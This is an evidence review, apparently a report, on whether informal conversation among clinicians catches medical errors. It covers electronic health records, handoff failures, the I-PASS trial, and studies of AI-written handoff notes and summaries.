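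These associations are consistent, but their cause is uncertain. People with settled lives tend to keep their doctor and may live longer anyway. Serious illness can also end the relationship, as when a frail patient moves into a care home and registers with its visiting doctor. Researchers adjust for differences they can find in the records, but records contain little about loneliness or a chaotic home life. Even if continuity saves lives, it may do so because patients trust a familiar doctor's advice or seek help sooner. The mortality figures don't show how many errors were caught, so they only weakly support the idea that relationships protect patients by catching mistakes.

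### What talk costs

Coiera and Tombs set out to study communication problems and found many. In just under 30 hours of observation, they recorded 96 attempts to use the telephone or paging system, or one every 18.5 minutes. The doctors started 43 of these contacts and received 23. One doctor made eight telephone calls and sent a page over 54 minutes to arrange a single scan. The observed staff sent nine pages and got answers to only three. Some doctors ignored the first page from their own ward because they assumed that a nurse with an urgent problem would page again.

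Interruptions can also cause errors. In *Improving Clinical Communication*, Parker and Coiera (2000) drew on laboratory research showing that people can forget what they intended to do when another task interrupts them only ten seconds later. A nurse who answers a question while preparing a drug might forget to give it, or might give it twice because she mistakes the memory of giving it for a memory of planning to. Parker and Coiera were applying general psychology to hospitals and did not count such errors. Coiera and Tombs found no evidence that the interruptions they saw harmed patients. Parker and Coiera also thought staff had good reasons to interrupt each other, because a conversation settles ambiguities immediately and lets both people stop worrying about the task.

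Human intermediaries distort messages too. A senior consultant in Bristol tried to transfer a patient to a colleague's team by passing the request through at least two other people. The request had changed so much by the time it arrived that it could have endangered the patient. If the two consultants had spoken directly, the second could have asked what the first meant. An accurate written message would also have been safer than a spoken one passed along a chain.

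Conversation can also leave out the people who know most. *The role of conversation in health care interventions* (Jordan, Lanham and colleagues, 2009) describes three American medical practices that held regular meetings to improve their work. At one, staff talked about problems among themselves but kept quiet at the meetings because they feared the doctors' reaction. The practice abandoned the meetings within weeks. At another, the office manager filled the team with supervisors whom the rest of the staff saw as favourites, and rumours spread that people might lose their jobs because of the meetings. At the third, doctors grew comfortable with staff disagreeing with them, and by the fifth meeting the team was handling two or three issues a week. Jordan's team chose these stories to illustrate a theory, so the stories show what can happen but not how often.

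Familiarity also leads people to stop checking what they think they know. Dialysis nurses interviewed for *Patient handoff from the perspective of nursing teams in hemodialysis units* saw the same patients so often that they thought they didn't need to pass on everything, particularly the details that identify a patient. Leaving these out saves time, but it becomes risky when a temporary nurse arrives or two patients swap chairs. Similarly, a doctor who has known a patient for 15 years may attribute a new pain to the patient's usual back trouble, when a doctor who didn't know the patient would order a scan.

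A conversation helps only the people who hear it. *Towards Open Information Management in Health Care* points out that someone who wasn't there may not know there is anything to ask about. If a patient tells the evening nurse that a drug makes her dizzy and the nurse writes nothing down, the morning nurse has no reason to hesitate before giving it.

### When an informal channel works

An informal channel can stop an error only if someone notices that something is wrong, has knowledge that doesn't come from the same source as the error, can reach a person able to correct it, and dares to speak.

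An error gets through if any one of these four conditions fails. The crews waiting to take off didn't notice the aircraft crossing the runway. A nurse in Bristol couldn't reach the doctor because her page went unanswered. The nurses in Hofling's experiment could read the maximum dose on the label, but 21 of them deferred to the caller. If each condition holds 80% of the time when the ones before it hold, people will catch only about 41% of errors (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). So a hospital will gain little from training staff to speak up if it leaves them with nobody to call.

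Independent knowledge is the easiest condition to lose without anyone noticing. Suppose a doctor prescribes penicillin after reading an AI summary that leaves out the patient's allergy to it. A nurse who heard the patient describe a rash from penicillin can object, but a nurse who knows the patient only from the summary has no reason to, and having more colleagues check the prescription against that summary won't reveal the error.

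## What did electronic health records do to these conversations?

Electronic health records (EHRs), the shared digital records that replaced paper charts, are the closest completed precedent for AI intermediaries. They put software between people who used to talk to each other. Hospitals had good reasons to want them, since nurses no longer had to decipher handwriting and doctors could read a chart from another building. In the United States, a 2009 law offered hospitals money to adopt EHRs and threatened to penalize those that had not by 2015. Many hospitals switched within a few years, which let researchers compare how staff talked before and after.

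### Orders that skip the nurse

In 2004, Joan Ash, Marc Berg and Coiera, who had followed the Bristol doctors and their pagers, argued that hospital software often treats communication as only a transfer of information. On that view, a doctor has communicated an order once the right words reach the right screen. This view leaves out the questions and answers a doctor and a nurse use to make sure they have understood each other.

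Computerised order entry made many of these exchanges unnecessary. Jones, Koppel and colleagues (2011), in *Guide to Reducing Unintended Consequences of Electronic Health Records*, warned hospitals that the new systems also removed checks. A nurse or clerk who handled a paper order might have noticed an error in it, whereas an electronic order goes straight to the pharmacy or laboratory. Nurses caught most of the ordering errors that were intercepted in Leape's Boston study, so hospitals risked losing an important check. They kept part of it, because a nurse who gives a drug still sees the order and can question it.

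*Computerized Physician Order Entry and Communication* (Dykstra, 2003) drew on five years of visits to hospitals in Virginia, California and Washington State. Staff described "an illusion of communication", in which a doctor typed an order and assumed somebody would act on it. One person pointed out that nobody assumed this about a handwritten order, because the doctor knew the paper hadn't gone anywhere and so phoned someone.

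The illusion caused the most trouble in the evening and at night, when a doctor might enter an order from elsewhere in the hospital and the nurse might not see it for three hours. One member of an intensive care team said an urgent dose of Lasix, a drug that removes excess fluid, could go ungiven for two hours because nobody had mentioned the order. Residents, the doctors in training who write most orders in American teaching hospitals, could now enter them without coming to the ward. It became harder to get residents to see patients who needed a visit, and a resident who orders a painkiller from another floor can't notice that the patient has turned grey.

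Dykstra's team saw much closer contact in an emergency room. A nurse asked a doctor whether he wanted to give 125 mg of a steroid, and he said yes as he entered the order. She had worked out the dose before he typed it, so she would probably have noticed if he had typed 1,250 mg.

According to Today's Hospitalist's *The brave new world of electronic communications*, nurses at a medical centre in Ann Arbor, Michigan, began calling meetings within two weeks of the start of electronic order entry because they had so much less contact with doctors. The doctors liked the new system, but the nurses had been used to paging them and discussing drug orders when they called back.

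Pharmacists had their own informal channel, the paper medication chart. *Pharmacist-Physician Communications in a Highly Computerised Hospital* cites research showing that they wrote notes on it to help nurses give drugs or to nudge doctors towards a better prescription. The doctor could read the note later, so the pharmacist did not have to interrupt anyone. Designers of some order entry systems have added electronic messages that do a similar job.

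Some doctors used the software to avoid a conversation they did not want. Jones and colleagues describe a teaching hospital where infectious disease specialists had to review residents' orders for certain powerful antibiotics. The software let residents order these drugs without approval, and some waited to order them until the specialists had gone off duty. The specialists often let the orders stand the next day, even when another drug would have been better, because changing antibiotics partway through treatment can cause problems.

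Abramson and Kaushal's *Situational (Un)Awareness* (2011) describes a case in which several people could have asked about a patient's missing antibiotics, but nobody did. A 75-year-old man came into hospital on a Tuesday evening with a dangerous infection of the bile ducts, and at 8 p.m. a doctor ordered intravenous antibiotics. The software scheduled the first dose for midnight, its next standard time. The pharmacist thought this was too late and changed it to 9 p.m., but he did not notice that the software had set the dose for 9 p.m. on Wednesday. Nurses on two shifts cared for the man without asking why he was getting no antibiotics. The senior doctor discovered that he had received none on Wednesday morning's ward round.

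The pharmacist, who was carrying out a formal check, spotted a real problem and then accidentally made it worse. The nurses probably learned when drugs were due from the same schedule that contained the error, so nothing on their screens looked wrong, though the diagnosis should still have made them wonder. Abramson and Kaushal think the man would probably have had his antibiotics that night if the doctor had told the nurse about the plan. The case shows how a nurse can lose the independent knowledge she needs to catch an error, though one case can't show how often this happens.

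### Measuring the change

Researchers at Tampa General Hospital in Florida measured communication before and after the hospital introduced a complete EHR in October 2011. They interviewed 75 groups in August 2011 and 123 in August 2012, each made up of a patient, the patient's nurse and the senior resident in charge of the patient's treatment. They used the same month so that the residents would have about the same amount of experience in both years.

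| | Before the EHR | After the EHR |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse had spoken with the doctor that day | 69% | 61% |
| Nurse had spoken with the doctor face to face | 67% | 51% |
| Patient had spoken with the doctor that day | 73% | 76% |
| Average agreement score | 25.00 | 23.26 |
| Patient correctly predicted the length of stay | 34% | 26% |
| Patient did not know how long the stay would be | 19% | 47% |

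Face-to-face contact between nurses and doctors clearly fell. Before the EHR, 50 of the 52 nurses who had spoken with the doctor had done so in person, compared with 63 of 75 afterwards. The changes in total contact, for both nurses and patients, were small enough to be due to chance. So some conversations moved to the telephone, where nurses can still ask questions without being able to show the doctor a physical sign such as a swollen leg.

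To calculate the agreement score, the researchers asked all three people about the main diagnosis, the day's tests, procedures, drug changes and specialist consultations, and the expected length of stay. Doctors on the research team compared the answers, giving two points for complete agreement and one for partial agreement. The average score fell by about a third of a standard deviation, a small effect, though the true fall could be anything from almost nothing to about three points. Agreement fell most clearly on the length of stay.

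Agreement on the plan is part of the common ground that makes an error stand out. But the Tampa researchers did not count errors, and a nurse who is wrong about the discharge date may still catch every wrong dose. Their before-and-after study also covered only one hospital, so other changes that year, such as in staffing, could have contributed to the result.

Leslie, Paradis and colleagues (2017) observed clinicians at work rather than relying on their recall, spending 446 hours over a year in three academic intensive care units. For 134 of those hours, they shadowed individual clinicians and timed their use of health information technology. Clinicians spent an average of 49% of their time using it in two of the units and 10% in the third. In the two high-use units, clinicians worked in what the researchers called silos, cut off from each other and from their patients. Communication and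 clinicians' awareness of what was going on around them suffered, and patients were less satisfied.

These results fit the ones from Tampa, but with only three units it is hard to rule out other explanations. For example, staff on a unit with sicker patients might have more computer work and less time to talk.

Digital imaging removed another reason to meet. When X-rays were on film, a doctor who wanted to see one often had to go to the reading room, where a radiologist was looking at it. Now the doctor can open the image on the ward, which is faster and often better for the patient. But a surgeon standing beside the radiologist might have said "she's mostly sore lower down", and the radiologist might then have looked at a part of the image the written request did not mention.

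*The Extent and Importance of Unintended Consequences* (Ash, Sittig and colleagues, 2007) covers many more hospitals. Members of the team had earlier identified nine types of unintended consequence of order entry, including changed communication, in fieldwork that included 390 hours of observation at five hospitals. The team then telephoned representatives of 176 American hospitals that used order entry. Of those who answered the question about communication, 84% said the changes were moderately to very important.

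The interviewees disagreed about whether the changes were good. In about half of the comments, they said that staff had less need to clarify orders, and in the other half, that people no longer communicated adequately. Most interviewees were information technology staff with a clinical background, who may have been inclined to see the system's benefits.

With electronic records, a nurse no longer has to phone a doctor to ask which drug a scrawled word names, which saves time and prevents mistakes. But during that call the nurse might also have mentioned that the patient had been vomiting all night, and the doctor might have realised that tablets were no use.

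### Time at the screen

EHRs also took up clinicians' time. *Rethinking the electronic health record through the quadruple aim* (Alami, Lehoux and colleagues, 2020) cites an American study in which outpatient doctors spent almost half of their time on the EHR and desk work and a third on clinical work. In another study it cites, primary care doctors spent 44% of their time on clerical work and 24% on communication and direct contact with patients.

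These figures don't show how much conversation the EHR replaced, because doctors used to spend time writing on paper charts and looking for missing ones. Some screen time also helps people catch errors. A doctor reading old results may discover that a patient reacted badly to a drug three years ago.

Alami and colleagues had also analysed ten major health technology projects that ran in Quebec between 1994 and 2015. Some health workers felt isolated because they had less contact with colleagues and fewer informal discussions in the corridor. The projects covered several kinds of technology, many of them connected to EHRs, so the record itself may not have been the main cause.

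Several studies have linked EHRs to stress and burnout, which could also weaken informal checks. A doctor and a nurse may still meet at the bedside, but an exhausted doctor is more likely to cut the nurse off or miss a change in the patient. Burnout has many other causes, including long hours and understaffing, so it is hard to say how much better software would reduce it. Some researchers had already proposed AI scribes to reduce the paperwork, but Alami and colleagues warned that another layer of technology might make the underlying problems worse and disrupt clinicians' dealings with colleagues and patients.

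### What people did instead

Staff found other ways to talk. The Tampa researchers cite a study which found that order entry harmed communication at first but that the harm was gone after a year. Their own second round of interviews took place ten months after the EHR arrived, so staff may still have been adjusting. One of Ash and colleagues' interviewees said that staff had initially thought they no longer needed to talk, but that this had improved a great deal. Many hospitals had to teach staff when to speak face to face.

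It is less clear that time alone solves the problem. Ash and colleagues found no relationship between how long a hospital had used order entry and how important its representative considered the changes in communication. But this result can't show whether communication recovered, because representatives could have rated the changes as important even if they thought communication had greatly improved.

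Some people talked more than before. Residents in Dykstra's study gathered to use the computers in team rooms, where they could easily consult each other. Talking to each other may be a poor substitute for talking to nurses as a way to catch errors. A nurse who has spent the day with a patient knows that he can't swallow, while a second resident has probably read the same chart as the first. But a resident may find it easier to tell another resident that a dose looks wrong.

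Patients could benefit too. They often left an appointment with questions they had forgotten to ask, and when they phoned later, a nurse or pharmacist could open the record and explain what the doctor had wanted. A patient who said "but I've never had asthma" during that call caught an error that might have gone unnoticed on a paper chart in the doctor's office.

Jones and colleagues describe a survey in which doctors said that email, instant messages and easier access to records had improved communication with colleagues and patients. They found email less useful for complicated cases. A cardiologist deciding whether to implant a defibrillator, a device that restarts a failing heart rhythm, wanted to hear how long the patient's primary care doctor really expected her to live. The cardiologist might not know to ask for that opinion in a message, and the primary care doctor might not want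 to put it in writing.

Text messages have become another way to question orders. Patient Safety Solutions' *Texting Errors Revealed* (2018) reports that nurses and pharmacists often text doctors to clarify an order, even though most hospitals ban orders by text. A nurse can send "did you mean 5 or 50?" without calling the doctor away from another patient. But the person who then enters the order often doesn't record where it came from, so a colleague who later doubts it may not know whom to ask.

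Patients' ratings are also mixed. *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds* compared American hospitals by how much they used different EHR functions. Among hospitals in the middle of the range, electronic ordering of drugs was associated with better ratings for communication with doctors, while electronic ordering of laboratory tests was associated with lower patient satisfaction. It's hard to see why the two kinds of ordering would affect patients in opposite ways, so other differences between the hospitals probably explain part of the pattern.

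### Were patients safer?

Hospitals introduced order entry to reduce medication errors, and there is good evidence that it did. *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, 2005) cites earlier studies that found reductions of 17% to 81%. Those studies mostly counted errors that might have hurt someone, and much less was known about actual injuries. Many also tested order entry together with software that advised doctors what to prescribe, so the benefit may have come partly from the advice.

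The Boston figures show how much the size of the reduction in ordering errors matters. Doctors there made 130 such errors, and 67 got through. If order entry cut the errors by 17% but also halved the number that nurses caught, doctors would make about 108 errors and about 78 would get through, so patients would be less safe. If it cut errors by 81%, doctors would make about 25. Even if nurses caught none of those and pharmacists caught the same share as before, about 23 would get through, roughly a third of the original number. Nobody measured how far nurses' catches fell.

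Koppel's team studied how order entry could also cause errors. They surveyed 261 residents and interns at a 750-bed teaching hospital, interviewed staff and watched them work, and identified 22 ways in which the system made errors more likely. For instance, if the pharmacy stocked a drug in 10 mg units, the screen showed 10 mg, and some doctors mistook this for the usual dose, which was 20 or 30 mg. In the previous three months, 73% of those surveyed had used the screen to find a low dose of an unfamiliar drug.

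People at the hospital were still correcting the software's errors. Nurses said they did not record up to 60% of doses when they gave them, because they would have had to stop, find a terminal and log on. Koppel and colleagues found that many doctors knew this and went to ask the nurses when they had given a drug whose timing mattered. Doctors also left some allergy checks to pharmacists, because the software warned about an allergy only after the doctor had ordered the drug. The pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4%.

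Supporters of order entry objected that the study covered one hospital with an outdated system, which dated from the late 1960s and which the hospital no longer used (American Medical News, 2005). Koppel and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied only one hospital and had not compared the system with paper, so their study can't show whether the software caused more errors than it prevented.

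The most worrying result came from Pittsburgh, where a study described in Time's *The Health IT Paradox* linked the introduction of electronic ordering to higher odds of death among children in intensive care. Under the new system, staff could no longer enter orders before a child arrived, entering them took longer, and doctors and nurses had fewer chances to talk at the bedside. Any of these changes could have delayed treatment. Children's hospitals in Seattle and at Stanford later introduced software from the same company without a similar rise in deaths, and at Stanford the death rate fell.

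The contrast suggests that how a hospital introduces such software matters at least as much as the software itself. Hospitals also improve care in many other ways over the same years, so the contrast doesn't show that children died in Pittsburgh because staff talked less, or that others survived at Stanford because of order entry.

Incident reports often don't establish the cause of an error either. *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, an analysis of reported medication errors, found that the reports varied so much in format and quality that researchers could assign a cause in only 403 cases, or 31%. Even a good report would seldom mention that a conversation had not taken place.

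The evidence that EHRs changed contact is much stronger than the evidence that the change hurt patients. The Tampa researchers didn't count errors when they measured contact, and Koppel's team, which studied errors, didn't measure how much less people talked. To show whether the change caused harm, researchers would need to count the errors that conversation caught before and after a hospital adopted the software, and separate the effect of reduced contact from the effects of confusing screens and slow ordering.

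### How AI differs from an electronic record

AI intermediaries could produce the same illusion of communication. A doctor who knows that software will summarise a patient's chart for the next nurse may see no need to phone her, just as doctors stopped phoning about orders they had typed. The nurse may then assume that the summary includes everything important.

The main difference is that an EHR mostly carries what people put into it, whereas generative AI composes new text. EHR software does sometimes change what people enter. In the antibiotic case, it changed "9 p.m." into 9 p.m. the next day, but it was following a fixed rule. Once staff understood the rule, they could warn each other about it, and a programmer could change it. An AI scribe's mistakes are less regular, so staff can't learn a simple rule for where to look for them.

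EHRs had already made it easier to fill a note with words that nobody had written for that visit. *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* found that clinicians at an academic hospital valued copying text from earlier notes because it saved time, and had invented workarounds to cope with their workload. Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who complains that notes full of copied and automatic text are almost unreadable. Readers can sometimes tell when text has been copied, though. If the same paragraph about a healing wound appears in six notes over three months, they may suspect that nobody has looked at the wound lately. An AI-written note reads as if someone wrote it about today's visit, even where it is wrong.

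AI could also catch errors that older software could not. When the pharmacist typed "9 p.m.", a system that took the diagnosis into account might have prompted him to confirm whether he meant tonight. That would have caught the error without a conversation.

When a nurse phones about an odd electronic order, the doctor who entered it can usually remember what it was for. If she phones about an odd sentence in an AI-written note, she may reach a doctor who skimmed and signed the note, has seen twenty patients since and doesn't know where the sentence came from.

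## Do handoff failures show that human talk is a poor safeguard?

If conversation causes much of the harm in hospitals, replacing some of it with AI could make patients safer even if people caught fewer errors by talking. Supporters of this view can point to handoffs. The most alarming figure is that 80% of serious medical errors involve miscommunication between caregivers during a handoff. It comes from a 2010 press release by the Joint Commission Center for Transforming Healthcare, an offshoot of the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals.

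### Where the figures come from

The press release called the 80% an estimate, and so does *Malpractice Risks in Communication Failures* (2015), a report by CRICO, the insurer of Harvard's hospitals. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* goes further, calling ineffective handoffs "responsible for" 80% of serious errors. But an error can involve a miscommunication that didn't cause it. If a surgeon accidentally cuts an artery and the day team forgets to tell the night team about the blood loss, the handoff makes things worse but didn't cause the bleeding.

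Clapper and Ching (2020), in *Debunking the Myth That the Majority of Medical Errors Are Attributed to Communication*, traced a similar claim, that nearly 70% of medical errors come from communication among staff, to a Joint Commission presentation. The presenter told them that 70% was the share of *communication* errors that involved staff. The Joint Commission's *Reducing Handoff Communication Failures and Inequities in Healthcare* (2024) can be misread in the same way. Its figure of 67% is the share of communication errors that relate to handoffs, so if communication caused 10% of all errors, handoffs would account for about 7%.

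Clapper and Ching also reviewed 42 studies of medical error and found that communication errors predominated in only four. However, they counted studies rather than errors, and they defined communication narrowly. For example, when someone left information out of a handoff, they tended to blame memory or judgement. Their review shows that the 70% claim lacks support, but not that communication errors are rare.

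The Joint Commission also collects reports of sentinel events, most of which involve a patient's death or serious harm. Its *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025) covers 1,575 of them. For the 776 falls, investigators listed 7,774 contributing factors, about ten per fall, and 6% of these factors were poor communication at a handoff or transition. If no fall listed this factor twice, it contributed to about 60% of the falls. For delayed treatment, the factor made up 3% of those listed, which by the same calculation means it contributed to between 30% and 45% of events. Hospitals report these events voluntarily, and the Joint Commission warns against using them to judge how often anything happens.

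CRICO's own data are more solid. Its analysts examined 23,658 malpractice cases filed from 2009 to 2013 and found that a communication failure had contributed to 7,149 of them, or 30%. Their broad definition included poor documentation and failure to read the medical record. In one case, a family doctor treated a man for pneumonia and saw blood tests that suggested early heart failure. The doctor referred him to a lung specialist without mentioning the tests, assuming the specialist would find them in the electronic record. The specialist thought his job was to check the man's lungs, and sent him away. The man became severely ill two days later and died in intensive care.

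This case counts as a communication failure, but the two doctors never spoke. A phone call might have saved the man, and so might an AI that put the blood tests at the top of the referral. A large share of malpractice cases can therefore involve communication failures without showing that conversation is dangerous.

CRICO's follow-up, *New Candello Report Reveals Communication Failures Between Providers and Patients are Rising* (2025), puts the share at 40% for 2014 to 2024. It also reports that failures between providers fell from 47% of communication cases to 45%. But the original report put them at 57%, so CRICO seems to have changed how it counts, which makes the trend hard to interpret.

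None of these sources can show how many errors people catch at handoffs. An error normally has to reach a patient to count as a sentinel event, and people seldom sue over one that a nurse corrected in time. The Joint Commission's *Inadequate hand-off communication* (2017) estimates that a typical teaching hospital may have more than 4,000 handoffs a day. Suppose two of those lead to harm, and in 40 others the incoming person notices a mistake. The hospital's lawyers may hear about the two harms but won't hear about the 40 mistakes. If the hospital then replaced all its handoffs with a system that never garbled a message, it would prevent the two harms, but some of the 40 mistakes might reach patients.

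Handoffs still often go wrong. KFF Health News' *Joint Commission* reports that ten hospitals and health systems that volunteered to study their handoffs found that 37% were defective. A defective handoff doesn't necessarily hurt anyone, but leaving handoffs as they were would be hard to defend at that rate.

### What happens in a handoff

A doctor handing over fifteen patients to a colleague at the end of a day shift first gathers what she needs from the records and her memory. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which junior doctors were more likely to rely on memory when information took longer to check, and made more errors as a result.

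She then decides what to mention. Clapper and Ching cite the surgeon Atul Gawande's observation that doctors leave out a lot because they don't expect it to matter. For instance, she may not mention that a patient refused lunch, which seems trivial at six o'clock but might help explain why he is confused at midnight.

Her colleague has to hear her correctly, often amid interruptions, and connect what she says to the right patient. He will probably be responsible for more patients than she was, most of whom he has never met, and have fewer senior doctors to ask. She may be asleep by the time he discovers that something is missing.

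Some gaps are easier to notice than others. The Joint Commission's 2017 alert describes an injured soldier who arrived at a rehabilitation unit confused and alone, with a pump for painkillers and a urinary catheter. The admitting nurse didn't know why he had either, but she could see them and so knew what to ask. If nobody had told her about an allergy, nothing would have prompted her to ask about it.

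A handoff also lets someone new look at the case. According to AHRQ, doctors are often still unsure of the diagnosis when a patient moves from the emergency department to a ward. Suppose an emergency doctor has spent three hours treating a 72-year-old man for a kidney stone and has stopped considering other explanations. When she describes the case to the ward doctor, he asks whether the man has had a kidney stone before. The man hasn't, and a first kidney stone at that age should make both doctors consider a leaking aorta, which can cause similar pain.

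The ward doctor might have had the same thought after reading the notes or examining the man, but talking makes it easy to ask what the emergency doctor ruled out and why. But if the emergency doctor says "definitely a stone" with enough confidence, the ward doctor may stop questioning the diagnosis too.

### The I-PASS trial

The best-known attempt to improve handoffs is I-PASS, named after the five things each handoff should include: illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, situation awareness (with plans for what might go wrong) and a synthesis by the person taking over. A resident handing over a child with asthma might say how sick the child is, summarise her treatment, ask for an oxygen check at midnight and explain what to do if the level has dropped. The incoming resident then restates the plan in his own words so that the first resident can correct any mistakes.

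In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014), researchers introduced I-PASS at nine hospitals. They also trained residents in handoffs and communication, taught senior doctors to observe them and give feedback, and ran a campaign to keep the programme going. According to The Hospitalist, the study ran from 2011 to 2013 in paediatric training programmes at hospitals in the United States and Canada. The researchers looked for errors themselves instead of waiting for staff to report them, and assessed handoffs using printed documents and audio recordings.

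Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable injuries from medical errors fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handoffs took no longer than before, and residents spent as much time with patients (Medical Xpress, 2014).

These are large improvements, and the researchers looked for errors in the same active way before and after the programme began. But they compared each hospital with its own past. They didn't randomise hospitals or follow others that didn't adopt the programme. Other safety efforts during those years could have contributed, and so could residents knowing that someone was watching them.

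Later results have been mixed. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs. Eight of the nine features they wanted to improve were still markedly better after 18 months, but they found no significant change in readmissions or complications such as urinary infections. Many other things affect whether an orthopaedic patient returns to hospital, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

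Hospitals also struggle to keep staff using the method. A pilot at MD Anderson Cancer Center halved communication errors in 2014, according to *MD Anderson flips script on handoff communication* in Becker's Hospital Review. By 2018, staff followed the I-PASS tool in the electronic record only 41.6% of the time, and the hospital launched a campaign to revive it.

### Was it the structure or the conversation?

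For AI, it matters which part of I-PASS reduced errors. If it was the template, software could fill it in, perhaps more reliably than a resident at the end of a night shift. If it was residents explaining things to each other and checking that they had understood, sending the same template by computer would lose much of the benefit. Starmer's team introduced all the parts together, so the trial can't separate the effect of the template from that of the conversation.

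Other studies are only suggestive. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which trainees' adherence to the handoff procedure rose from 73% to 96% after they got a structured electronic tool, and communication errors fell by half. This suggests that structure helps, though the tool may have worked partly by giving people a better basis for talking. Stenquist's results show that written handoffs can become more complete without a detectable change in patient outcomes, but they can't show that a conversation would have helped.

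Four of the five parts of I-PASS could go into a document, but the fifth, the receiver's synthesis, needs the other person to respond. Like reading back a telephone order, synthesis can expose a mishearing, but it can also expose a misunderstanding. If the outgoing resident says "give 40 milligrams if her weight goes up" and the incoming resident answers "so I give her 40 now", the answer shows that he missed the condition.

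But a read-back mainly tests whether the message arrived intact. If the outgoing doctor wrongly says that a patient has no allergies, her colleague will repeat "no allergies" and both will be satisfied. He lacks independent knowledge of the patient, one of the four things an informal channel needs. He can catch the error only if something else makes him doubt it, such as an allergy wristband he noticed, or if he asks how she knows.

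The Joint Commission wanted hospitals to use both structure and conversation in handoffs. Its alert told them to standardise what people communicate and to avoid handoffs that were "solely electronic or paper". If people couldn't meet, they were to use the telephone or video. Its accreditation standard at the time required an opportunity for discussion between the giver and receiver of information.

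### Handoff notes written by AI

In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI could write the note that accompanies a patient from the emergency department to a ward. They trained Llama 2, an early open model, on records from a New York hospital. Three emergency doctors then rated AI and physician notes for 50 patients on a scale of 1 to 5.

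| | AI-written | Physician-written |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Readability | 4.00 | 4.64 |
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Safety ratings of 2, indicating a significant risk | 11 of 150 | 1 of 150 |

The raters judged safety as if nobody would correct the AI's note, although the hospital planned to have doctors edit it. They found no life-threatening errors. The few invented statements posed little risk, and the more serious problems came from missing information and faulty reasoning. All three raters were on the research team and had helped prepare the training data, and some of their co-authors worked for the company Abstractive Health. Independent raters might therefore have scored the notes differently.

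Automated scoring gave the opposite result. On a measure of how closely a note matched the patient's records, the AI scored 0.69 and the physicians 0.46, partly because physicians often added things they knew from outside the records. A doctor who writes "wife says he isn't himself" may be passing on the most useful fact in the note, but software that compares the note with the chart will find no support for it.

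Llama 2 is far behind current models, so its faulty reasoning is weak evidence of what AI can do now. But even a better model can't include what the doctor noticed and never recorded. It would need another source, such as a recording of the doctor's conversation with the wife, or the doctor's answers to questions before the note is finished.

Studies of other systems also find that omissions matter. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarise 100 emergency visits. Reviewers found both invented and missing information, but rated the potential harm as low on average. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on summaries built into their record system. The physicians mostly liked the summaries,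 and when they found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. They could report only the omissions they noticed, so the true number was probably higher.

There is less evidence about discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. In earlier work, members of Hartman's team found that 62% of AI-written accounts of a hospital stay met the standard of care for a formal discharge summary. The doctor who reads a summary may work in another town and be unable to ask a quick question.

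Some errors are hard to spot without asking. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, an AI wrote that a doctor had raised a patient's dose of diabetes medication because the diabetes was getting worse. The doctor was actually increasing the dose as planned, after the patient had tolerated the starting dose. The summary gave the right drug and dose, so a new doctor would have had little reason to doubt the explanation and might have added a second drug. If the first doctor had been there, the new doctor could have found the mistake by asking why the dose went up.

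A reader can also question an AI. Software that links each sentence to its source could show the new doctor that the record doesn't mention worsening diabetes. This might be quicker than finding the first doctor, and the software would be available at three in the morning. But it can't show what worried the first doctor unless she recorded it.

### Combining a person's report with the computer's log

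Bishop and colleagues tried to combine what people remember with what a computer records. Thirteen students played a ten-minute game in which they fetched medicines and carried messages for five patients in a simulated hospital. Each then had five minutes to write a report for someone who would take over. The computer logged where players went and what they picked up, but not what the characters told them.

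The researchers' software turned the report and the log into two lists of facts and marked where they agreed or conflicted. It then removed facts that later events had made out of date, and a language model wrote a new report from what remained. To score the reports, the researchers estimated how much searching each would save the next player and how much effort its false statements would waste.

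The combined reports saved a median of 549 units of effort, compared with 159 for the students' own reports. The loss from false statements was 46 units in the combined reports and 136 in the students'. When the researchers simply gave the same model both sources and asked for a report, it saved a similar amount of effort, but the loss from false statements was 180 units. So checking the sources against each other seemed to prevent many errors.

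That advantage disappeared with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Given both sources and a single prompt, it saved at least as much effort as the more elaborate method and added no more false statements. Good models may therefore not need special software to reconcile a nurse's account with the electronic record, at least in a simple game.

About 35% of the clauses in the students' reports earned no points because they gave advice or warnings, such as to focus on one patient at a time, instead of describing the current state of the game. The software also tracked conflicts between a student's account and the log but did not show them in the final report. If a student wrote that a patient was in Room 2 and the log listed her in Room 4, the next player would not have known to ask about it.

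No next player took over, so the study measured the quality of the reports but not whether they helped anyone. The students also had no chance to answer questions.

### What AI would have to beat

The I-PASS results suggest that hospitals can make handoffs safer by organising the conversation, without making it longer. It is therefore fairer to compare an AI summary with an organised handoff than with a tired doctor's hurried account of fifteen patients, which the summary may well improve on.

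AI could also help with handoffs. Software might draft the patient summary and action list. The outgoing doctor would then correct them and add what worries her, and the incoming doctor would ask questions and restate the plan. Bishop and colleagues describe a deployment in several hospitals where AI drafted nurses' handover documents and nurses had to verify them. It saved time on documentation. Staff could spend that time talking, though a hospital might instead give each nurse another patient.

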